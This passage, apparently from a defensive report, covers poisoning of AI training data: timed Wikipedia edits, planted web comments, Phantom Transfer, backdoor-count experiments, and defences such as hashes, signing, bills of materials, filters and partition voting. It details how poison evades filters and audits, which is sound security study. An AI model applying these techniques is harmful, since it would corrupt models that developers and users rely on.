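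The check also discards a lot of good data. Conceptual Captions 3M had 3.3 million images when it came out in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized or re-encoded its pictures. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes slightly, would save most of these. But attackers can design a poisoned image that has the right perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence.

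Several maintainers acted on the research, and six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but the option protects only developers who turn it on. Three large datasets released after the first version of the research, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when the researchers updated their results.

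### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a different problem because it already logs every edit, and volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes. But the live site bans crawlers, so developers train on complete copies, called snapshots, that Wikipedia makes twice a month. An attacker can exploit this schedule with the well-timed edit described earlier, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning.

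The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach a particular article. English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on the 1st and the 20th of the month. The program goes through the articles in order of ID number, takes nearly a day, and runs at about the same speed each time. If it reached an article six hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. The researchers could usually predict the moment to within about half an hour, and they knew the time of the previous visit about as precisely. They also found that about 32% of reversals over 18 months of edits came more than an hour after the edit.

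From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, a figure the NSA guidance repeats. It is the share of malicious edits that would get into the snapshot if the attacker edited every article once, at the best moment, and nobody blocked him. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts, so he would not reach every article. If he edited 1,000 articles, he could expect about 65 of the edits to survive. At that rate, he would need about 3,850 edits to place 250 poisoned articles, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the October 2025 experiment. The researchers made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the estimate on the real site.

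Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the schedule more predictable.

Wikipedia's volunteers find most vandalism, so the remedy is to give them time to do so before the copy becomes final. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit them. If vandalism takes an average of two and a half hours to detect, Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could instead hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Of the malicious edits that editors eventually reverse, about half remain after five minutes, but only a tenth remain after a day.

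Neither change would help much with an article few people read, or with an edit that looks correct to a human reviewer. It isn't clear whether Wikipedia has adopted either. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. The NSA guidance, published two years later, still describes the snapshots as happening at known times and recommends both changes.

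### Why a web crawl has no original to check against

A hash is useful when someone trustworthy has seen the right version, and a delay is useful when someone is reviewing the changes. A raw web crawl meets neither condition. No maintainer approved the billions of pages in Common Crawl, so there is no approved version to hash. Comparing this month's page with last month's doesn't help much either, because a news site may legitimately replace its whole front page every hour.

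A developer should compute hashes after downloading the crawl to detect any later tampering with their copy. They can't use these hashes to detect poison that was already on a page when the crawler fetched it, because the hashes are computed from a copy that includes the poison.

An attacker doesn't need his own website to poison training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming anyone, they posted nothing and replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for the public dataset Dolma 3.

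Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%, or about one success in 750 attempts. Even at this rate, an attacker who posts comments automatically could place 250 poisoned pages with about 190,000 attempts. The estimate is probably too high for a real attack, because it assumes that every site would accept the comment, and many have moderators or spam filters. The researchers also tried advertisements, which let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but found that the advertisement's text doesn't reach the crawler's output.

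There is now some direct evidence that deliberately corrupted pages get into these collections. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the output of Poison Fountain and of two "tarpits", programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It found 564 documents in Common Crawl, from three sites disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a pretraining dataset. One page of nonsense will hardly affect a model, but no access control prevented it from being included.

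The NSA and its partners suggest trusting an item from a crawl only if it appears on many websites, an idea they take from Carlini and colleagues. This test would stop an attacker who controls one expired domain, but it might not stop one who controls a large group of sites. The Pravda network already publishes similar claims on many sites at once, and simply counting sites could make that look like agreement. The test would also reject accurate information that only one site has published.

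### Signed models

Most organisations, like the hospital, leave the crawling to the company that supplies their model. They can at least check that the file they downloaded is the one the developer released. Attackers have replaced models and compromised the sites that distribute them, according to surveys cited in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

Developers have had a common way to sign models since 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that can sign models of any format or size. The tool computes a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs the result. Developers can sign through Sigstore, an existing project for signing software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore gives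 the developer a short-lived key tied to a login and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no permanent key for a thief to steal, and the developer can check the log for signatures he didn't make.

The person checking a model has to specify whose signature they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An attacker can also sign a model with a valid signature of their own, so if the hospital only checks that some signature is present, it will accept the attacker's.

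Google (2025), which helped to build the model-signing tool, says it lets users verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". This helps users detect an altered copy uploaded under a familiar name, but not poison that entered during training, because the developer will sign the model without knowing it is poisoned. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, mention poisoned datasets alongside tampered models as risks the industry is responding to. A buyer could wrongly conclude that a signed model is safe from both.

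Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, but calls this an experiment in making signing easier.

It is much less clear how many customers check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* reports that on the download path enforcement "remains manual", so someone has to decide to run the check. The study also describes a program in a Red Hat product that can check a model's signature before a service starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that service for checking. Most of the download programs for PubFig and FaceScrub ignored the hashes for years, and unchecked signatures would be just as useless. A security team can fix this with tools it already understands,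 by refusing to load any model that lacks a valid signature from an approved publisher.

### Bills of materials and supplier certificates

The hospital can use a signature to check who released a model, but not what went into it. A bill of materials is supposed to supply that information. Software companies already use such lists to record a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, customers can check whether their software includes that component. A bill of materials for AI would also name the datasets. If researchers later found a backdoor in a public dataset, the hospital could look up whether its model was trained on it.

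In May 2026, governments agreed on the minimum these lists should contain. The G7 (2026) guidance, led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies, divides these elements into seven groups, one of which covers the datasets used at each stage of a model's life. The French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to be revised as the technology changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, though the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) thinks it may become a reference point in contracts and purchasing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidance acknowledges a list alone is "not sufficient" for security, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those scanners can look up known flaws in software, but there is usually no entry for a poisoned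 dataset.

Much of the information is missing anyway. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to build a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The tool used whatever each model's publisher had put on the site. The bills of materials averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Only 38,542, or 39%, named any dataset.

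The score measures whether the publisher filled in a field, not whether the entry is true. A list can also name a dataset without giving the version the developer used or its hash, and for a dataset like LAION-400M, the copy a developer downloaded may differ from everyone else's. The study shows how little a customer could find out by looking, but it doesn't show that any supplier publishes a list, since the researchers generated all of them themselves.

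The NSA and its partners go further and suggest that buyers require a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or model, stating that the product is free of "known compromised data". They also want the makers of large models to give assurances about their sources, and advise caution with any model that lacks such assurances. Public evidence that buyers demand these certificates, or that suppliers issue them, is hard to find. A small hospital has little power to insist on one from a large AI company.

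The certificate also covers only "known" poison, so a supplier who has never looked for any can truthfully provide one. The agencies' other request is more demanding. They would like suppliers to describe how they filter their data and provide test results showing that the filters work. A buyer could then compare suppliers without relying only on their promises, as long as the tests included the kind of poison an attacker would use.

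## Screening training data for poison

A supplier's promise to filter its data is only as useful as its filters. Unlike access control and hashes, screening examines the data itself, so it can catch poison that arrived without anyone breaking a rule. Filters are good at removing poison that looks strange but much worse at catching poison designed to pass them. On a dataset the size of a web crawl, even an excellent filter flags far more harmless documents than people can check.

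### Signatures and anomalies

Security teams already screen files and network traffic in two ways. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines both for software that watches for break-ins. Signature detection looks for patterns defined in advance as undesirable, as antivirus software does when it compares a file with a list of known malware. It catches known attacks quickly but misses new ones, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a computer and flags whatever is unusual. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to gradually train it to treat his activity as normal.

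Antivirus signatures work because criminals send the same malware to thousands of victims. Once one victim reports it, the antivirus company can protect the rest. Very few people have caught poison in use, so no comparable list of poison signatures exists, and an attacker can easily change a trigger word. Signatures are mainly useful against material that somebody has already publicised. For example, a developer could use them to block Poison Fountain's known output or the Pravda network's sites.

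An antivirus company can also run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does. A training example cannot be tested this way, because its effect appears only after a model has learned from it along with many others. Measuring that effect would mean training the model twice, once with the example and once without, which is far too expensive to do for more than a few suspicious examples. Most screening methods therefore judge an example by how it looks.

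### How the main methods work

The simplest filters apply rules to each example separately. A rule might discard pages that contain certain words, come from certain sites or have more symbols than letters. Developers already use such rules to remove junk from web crawls, and the rules stop some poison by accident. The Dolma 3 filters, for example, removed most of the comments that Graf and colleagues tested. Rules take little compute, and an analyst can see why a rule discarded a page. But the twelve harmless notes containing "qv7" would pass unless someone had already added "qv7" to the list of banned words.

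A word-frequency filter counts how often each word appears in the suspect data and compares the result with a trusted dataset. A made-up word that appears twelve times in the suspect data and never in the trusted dataset will stand out, but an attacker can avoid this by using an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

Outlier detection looks for whole examples that differ from the rest. Suppose that patients labelled "routine" in a hospital's records have an average pulse of 75, and an attacker adds records with a pulse of 150 and the same label. A filter that discards records far from their group's average would remove the added records, which are 75 above it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes this method and four others. One of the others checks whether each example has close neighbours. Another trains a model on all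 the data and discards the examples that the model fits badly.

With all five, the defender decides how much data to discard, perhaps the most unusual 5%. For the hospital, that would be 2,500 of its 50,000 records. Many of those would belong to real patients with rare conditions, and the model already has few examples of such patients to learn from.

Some poisoned examples look ordinary but stand out in the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) when it processes them. Two methods from 2018 rely on this. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then records its activations for each example. In the stop-sign attack, the images labelled as speed limits include real speed-limit signs and a few stop signs with yellow stickers. The model has learned to recognise the real speed-limit signs by their digits and the mislabelled stop signs by their stickers, so the two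 groups produce different activations.

Activation clustering sorts the examples with each label into two groups by their activations and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations for a label vary most and removes the examples furthest along it, because a shared trigger tends to push poisoned examples there. Both methods require an extra training run before the real one. A company can afford that for a fine-tuning set, but it would be very expensive for pretraining a large model.

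A developer can also have a language model read each example and judge whether it looks malicious. Because the model can take meaning into account, it may flag a medical answer that gives dangerous advice in ordinary words. But it has to process every example in full, which takes much more computation than applying a rule, and it can only flag what it recognises as suspicious.

A different kind of check, comparing independent sources, can reject a false claim that looks entirely normal. For web crawls, the NSA and its partners suggest counting the websites that carry an item. This conflicts with their advice to remove duplicates and near-duplicates because repetition can skew a model. A developer who wants to do both has to count the sources before deleting the copies.

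### How few documents are enough

How accurate a filter needs to be depends on how much poison has to get past it. The best evidence is the October 2025 experiment described earlier, reported in full in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

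The researchers added the trigger to ordinary text and calculated the perplexity of what each model wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable text is, so gibberish scores very high. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on every size of model, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

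The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The researchers found the same pattern in a smaller experiment in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

They also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Collecting more clean data would therefore have done little to protect organisations that fine-tune models but never pretrain them.

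Souly and colleagues used fairly small models. They also tested only simple backdoors, and they don't know whether a more complicated behaviour would need more poison. They put the poison directly into the training data, so no filter could remove it first. An attacker would therefore need 250 documents to survive screening, and may have to plant many more. Much of each document was random gibberish, which a perplexity filter would probably have caught.

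The experiment also did not test whether the backdoors would last through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that backdoors can, reporting that those planted during pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, training on people's preferences and a further stage in which the model practises tasks with checkable answers. Its poisoned documents stated the connection between the trigger and the behaviour as a fact, without any gibberish, so a perplexity filter would be much more likely to pass them.

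### False alarms in 260 million documents

Suppose a developer has 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, about as much text as the largest model in the experiment was trained on. An attacker has poisoned 250 of them, or about one in a million. The developer's filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 248 |
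| Harmless | 259,999,750 | about 260,000 |

The filter has caught nearly all the poison, but only one flagged document in about 1,050 is poisoned. Spending a minute on each flagged document would take one person about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A reviewer who had read a thousand harmless documents in a row might also miss a poisoned one, especially if it looked like the "qv7" notes.

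People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because false positives among the healthy greatly outnumber real cases.

He applies the same arithmetic to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. He expects the person on duty to ignore the alarms at that rate. No one had studied this in computer security, but he cites research on power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are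 false. For half the alarms on the 260 million documents to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in a million.

### What the filter is still worth

A developer can delete every flagged document without reading it, whereas a network's security officer can't disconnect everyone who sets off an alarm. Deleting the flagged documents would remove 0.1% of the data, which hardly matters for a dataset of this size, and would leave only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

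An attacker who expects this filter has to plant about 25,000 documents for 250 to get through. If he planted them by posting comments, he would need about 19 million attempts instead of 190,000, at the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated. The sites he used would be more likely to notice that many attempts.

The developer would also be more likely to discover the attack. The filter would now flag 24,750 poisoned documents along with the same 260,000 harmless ones, so a random sample of 100 flagged documents would contain about nine poisoned ones. If the attacker had planted only 250, the sample would usually contain none. An analyst who reads a small sample of the deleted documents before each training run could therefore detect a large attack in an afternoon, as long as a human reader can recognise the poison.

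Much weaker filters help too. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. The attacker would need to plant 625 documents to get 250 past the filter.

All these figures apply only if the attacker cannot tell which of his documents will pass the filter. If he has a copy of it, he can test his documents first and plant only the ones that pass, so he again needs only 250. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the details of their filters secret, but the NSA and its partners want suppliers to describe their filtering methods to customers. A supplier could partly meet both aims by publishing its filters' test results but not their exact rules and thresholds.

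Deleting every suspicious record is also less attractive when the dataset is small. A hospital with 50,000 records, for example, can't easily replace the rare cases a filter removes.

### Attackers who know the filter

Filters can look more effective in tests than they are. In 2018, Koh and colleagues found that five outlier filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, but those attacks had not been designed to evade filters. They then designed three attacks that were, and all three got past a broad range of filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier that labeled film reviews positive or negative rose from 12% to 29%.

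One idea behind the attacks was to put poisoned examples close together. Suppose the hospital's filter discards any record that is far from its five nearest neighbours. A single record of a routine patient with a pulse of 150 would be far from all the others, so the filter would remove it. If the attacker adds six such records with nearly identical values, each has the other five as close neighbours, and all six pass. The other idea was to look for the most damaging examples that the filter would still accept. The attacker might use a pulse of 110 instead of 150, and add more records to make up for the smaller effect of each.

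The researchers gave their attackers many advantages. The attackers knew the clean training data, the training method and even the test questions, and their targets were simple classifiers. Three per cent is also a large share for an outsider to control, equal to 7.8 million documents in the example above. Still, a filter's success against attackers who ignored it is poor evidence of how well it will work against attackers who have read about it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes a similar criticism of spectral signatures and activation clustering, because they also assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones.

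*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly for language models. The paper examined poison hidden in training data that was presented as a way to improve a model's scores on standard tests. A perplexity filter with a false-positive rate below 5% caught between 0% and 2.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the task. A second filter, which discards examples that a model still fits badly after some training, also caught few.

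Both filters look for text that is unusually hard to predict, while the poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. For two of the three tasks, a perplexity filter that instead discarded the most predictable examples would have separated poisoned from clean text quite well. But a defender would have to know in advance whether the poison was easier or harder to predict than clean text, and the next attacker could make it harder.

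Some newer methods judge a training example more by its likely effect on the model than by its content. *GradSentry* (2026) calculates how each fine-tuning example would change the model's parameters. The paper reports that poisoned examples tend to produce more scattered changes than clean ones, and that removing the poisoned examples stopped several kinds of backdoor without making the model worse at its normal task. The method needs a lot of memory because it calculates the changes for every example separately, and its developers have not tested it on pretraining.

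### Poison with nothing visibly wrong

In 2025 researchers discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A model that has been told to love cats, called the teacher, writes lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any list that contains anything else, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. Afterwards the student is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although a reviewer who checked every list it trained on would have found only numbers.

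The effect had limited use for attackers because it mostly failed when the teacher and the student were different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) removed that limitation and used data that a company might really train on. The researchers started with Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday requests, such as explaining a term or rewriting a sentence. A teacher model instructed to admire one of four targets (the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or Stalin) answered the requests briefly. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the target or in which another model detected any sympathy for it.

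The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. After training on it, students often named the target when asked for their favourite country, president, religion or historical figure. GPT-4.1, for example, named Reagan in about 80% of cases. Students trained on ordinary concise answers almost never named the targets.

The study reports that the attack survived 11 defences that work on the data alone. One was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The others were two versions of a word-frequency filter, two versions of a language-model judge, a program that paraphrased every answer, four outlier methods (including activation clustering and spectral signatures), and a classifier trained on samples of the poison itself. The stronger version of the judge was given exact details of how the attack worked and what its target was. The judges and word-frequency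 filters each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The ordinary versions of these filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did no better than chance.

The figures below show how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each of four defences.

| Target | Random 10% deleted | Judge that knew the attack | Answers paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
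| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That seems too pessimistic for this model, since paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets. It appeared to increase the rate for the United Kingdom, but each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of 16 points may be chance. Paraphrasing helped less with the larger GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the attack completely for Stalin, but it was trained on samples of the poison, which no real defender would have.

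It isn't clear how the preference gets through. It passes between different models and often survives paraphrasing, so the researchers suspect that models learn similar associations between writing styles and subjects, and that these associations are too faint to notice in any single answer. Some answers in the pro-British dataset may show such associations. In one, the teacher responded to the death of a friend's pet with "Oh, love, how dreadful", and in another it listed bin liners among the things people forget to buy for a party. The judge that knew about the attack removed both, but most of the poisoned answers were as plain as a temperature conversion.

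### How far Phantom Transfer applies

In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, which makes the results for some of the defences hard to interpret. The four outlier methods look for examples that differ from a clean majority, and those datasets had none. Deleting some of the examples also leaves the rest poisoned.

The judge faced a similar difficulty because it was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had already used to remove every answer in which it detected sympathy for the target. A different judge might have found more poisoned answers. A careful attacker might well filter the data in the same way, but only if he knew or guessed which model the defender would use.

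The attacker also needs a large share of the data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples, the attack's strength depended on the share that was poisoned. Using 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found instead that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not. The results differ possibly because a trigger is rare, so clean examples hardly ever contradict what the model learns about it, whereas every clean answer slightly weakens a general preference.

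At a poison rate of 40%, an attacker would have to supply 20,000 examples to a fine-tuning set of 50,000. Someone who posts comments on other people's websites can't realistically do that. A firm that sells ready-made fine-tuning data could, and so could anyone who controls the model a company uses to generate its training examples. With provenance records, the company could at least see that so much of its data came from one place.

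The underlying effect may also not be robust. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in about 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in about 13% when given none. An untrained model mentioned them in about 9%.

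Nief and colleagues experimented with lists of numbers, not with Phantom Transfer, which uses ordinary language. Phantom Transfer has also proved less fragile in one respect, since it works across different models. But Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for the models they trained on their own computers, so Phantom Transfer may share some of these weaknesses.

Checking the finished model worked better than screening the data, at least for the simplest version of the attack. The researchers asked each model about its preferences and had another model judge whether the answers were suspicious. The judge flagged the poisoned models in 100% of cases, but also flagged a clean model in 30%. In a second method, the auditor writes the start of a revealing sentence, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model finishes it. This gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to interrogate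 another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

The audits did much worse when the researchers added a trigger. In this version, the researchers poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, and the models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. An auditor who asked about religion without mentioning him would usually have seen normal answers. The stronger judge and the paraphrasing program did not remove this backdoor from the data either.

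### What filters do stop

In the same study, Draganov and colleagues tested the filters on cruder poison before trying them on Phantom Transfer, and the filters worked well. On one dataset, which contained a backdoor with the made-up trigger "BadMagick", both the ordinary word-frequency filter and the ordinary judge caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter flagged no harmless examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them.

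A judge given a description of what to look for also did well on less obvious poison. In one test, the researchers hid coded messages in 1,035 answers to harmless multiple-choice questions and mixed them with 1,035 normal answers. Given a description of the code, the judge found every coded answer and raised no false alarms. Real defenders rarely have such a description before an attack, but an investigation afterwards may reveal how the poison works. They could then use the description as an antivirus company uses a new signature.

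Nobody knows what share of real attackers would use crude poison, because there are so few confirmed cases. In ordinary security, though, many attackers reuse published tools and choose easy targets. A filter that stops such attackers is worth having even if it would not stop a research team. The NSA and its partners recommend repeating such screening before every training or fine-tuning run, though they expect only a best effort at web scale.

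Reviewing flagged records is much more manageable for an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data. If the hospital ran the ordinary judge over its 50,000 records and the judge wrongly flagged 7.8% of them, as it did with the clean dataset, staff would have 3,900 records to check. At a minute each, that would take 65 hours, and staff could keep the rare genuine cases instead of deleting them. At the same rate, 260 million documents would produce about 20 million false alarms and 338,000 hours of work.

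## Training methods that tolerate some poison

A filter has to recognise poison before it can remove it. Another approach accepts that some poison will get in and arranges the training so that a small amount cannot change the model's answers. Engineers use the same principle, redundancy, when they give an aircraft several flight computers so that the working ones can outvote one that fails. In machine learning, redundancy can provide a mathematical guarantee, which no filter offers. But the guarantee usually covers only a few poisoned examples, and redundancy makes the model less accurate.

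### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The standard method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps.

1. A program computes a hash of each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of k parts. The hash depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds one example can't push others into different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.

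2. The developer trains a separate model on each part. Training normally involves some chance, so the developer sorts the examples and fixes the random choices in advance. Two runs on the same part then produce exactly the same model.

3. All k models classify each new input, and the most popular answer wins. If two answers tie, a fixed rule decides between them.

Each example belongs to one part, so adding or removing it can change only one model's vote. That can narrow the winner's lead by at most two, when a vote moves from the first choice to the second. If the first choice has n1 votes and the second has n2, then, ignoring ties, the answer stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes at most (n1 − n2)/2 examples, rounded down.

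Suppose 250 models classify a picture of a stop sign, with 160 voting "stop", 70 "speed limit" and 20 something else. The lead is 90, so adding or removing 45 examples could at worst tie the vote at 115 each. The answer can therefore withstand 45 changes if the tie rule favours "stop", or 44 if it favours "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

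The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data, because he counts the votes of models trained on the data he has. If no more than 45 examples are poisoned, the clean data would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

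However, each guarantee applies to a single answer, and the lead varies from one input to the next. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure in advance how large the lead will be on inputs that contain it. The guarantee also applies to wrong answers.

### The cost of tolerating 250 examples

In the October 2025 experiment, 250 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor. To withstand that many, the winning answer needs a lead of 500 votes. That takes at least 500 models, and with exactly 500, all of them must agree. If the hospital split its 50,000 records this way, each model would train on about 100. Only 200 records mention the rare heart condition, so at least 300 of the 500 models would have no case of it in their training data. Those models could easily outvote the rest and give wrong answers for patients with the condition, even without an attack.

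Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker could add or remove with the model still classifying at least half the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
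|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to learn that a model trained on only 20 of them was right about half the time. When 3,000 such models voted, they were right 93% of the time, probably because their mistakes were scattered over the nine other digits. With photographs, which are harder to learn, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the models so much worse that the guarantee fell from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half the images.

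These guarantees are pessimistic because they assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. Real attacks often need many more. In the October 2025 experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few. If the developer had split that training data among three models, each would have received about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the attack might well have failed. But an attacker who expected the split could plant 750 documents instead. Splitting the data would also have left each model with only a third of the text to learn from.

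### Guarantees against false labels

A hired labeller can usually falsify labels but not the records themselves. Every model can then safely train on all the examples without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided into parts, one for each model. This helped a lot on CIFAR-10, where Levine and Feizi used 1,000 parts and reached 89% accuracy and a median guarantee against 392 false labels.

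More recent work suggests that so many parts may not be necessary. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one was enough. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 false labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. They could also guarantee some answers from a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the data.

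The figure of 219 is still lower than the 392 from 2020, although the two studies used different models and defined the median slightly differently. The new calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider. It doesn't cover an attacker who can add examples.

### Why data-hungry tasks are hard to protect

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defence. If the best possible learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. For the hospital's 50,000 records, that would be roughly 50 poisoned records if the task takes 1,000 records to learn, and roughly 500 if it takes 100. This is because, if one record in 1,000 is poisoned,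 a random 1,000 records will contain about one poisoned record on average.

Wang and colleagues proved this for several simplified tasks, but it remains a conjecture for real ones. If it is true, splitting and voting is already close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. Wang's team tested this improvement by training each model on altered copies of its images as well as the originals. At similar accuracy, the vote could withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

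### Language models

A pretrained language model can learn a new task from very few examples, so the method is promising for fine-tuning. But a language model writes one token at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) dealt with this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* by making the models agree on each token before moving to the next.

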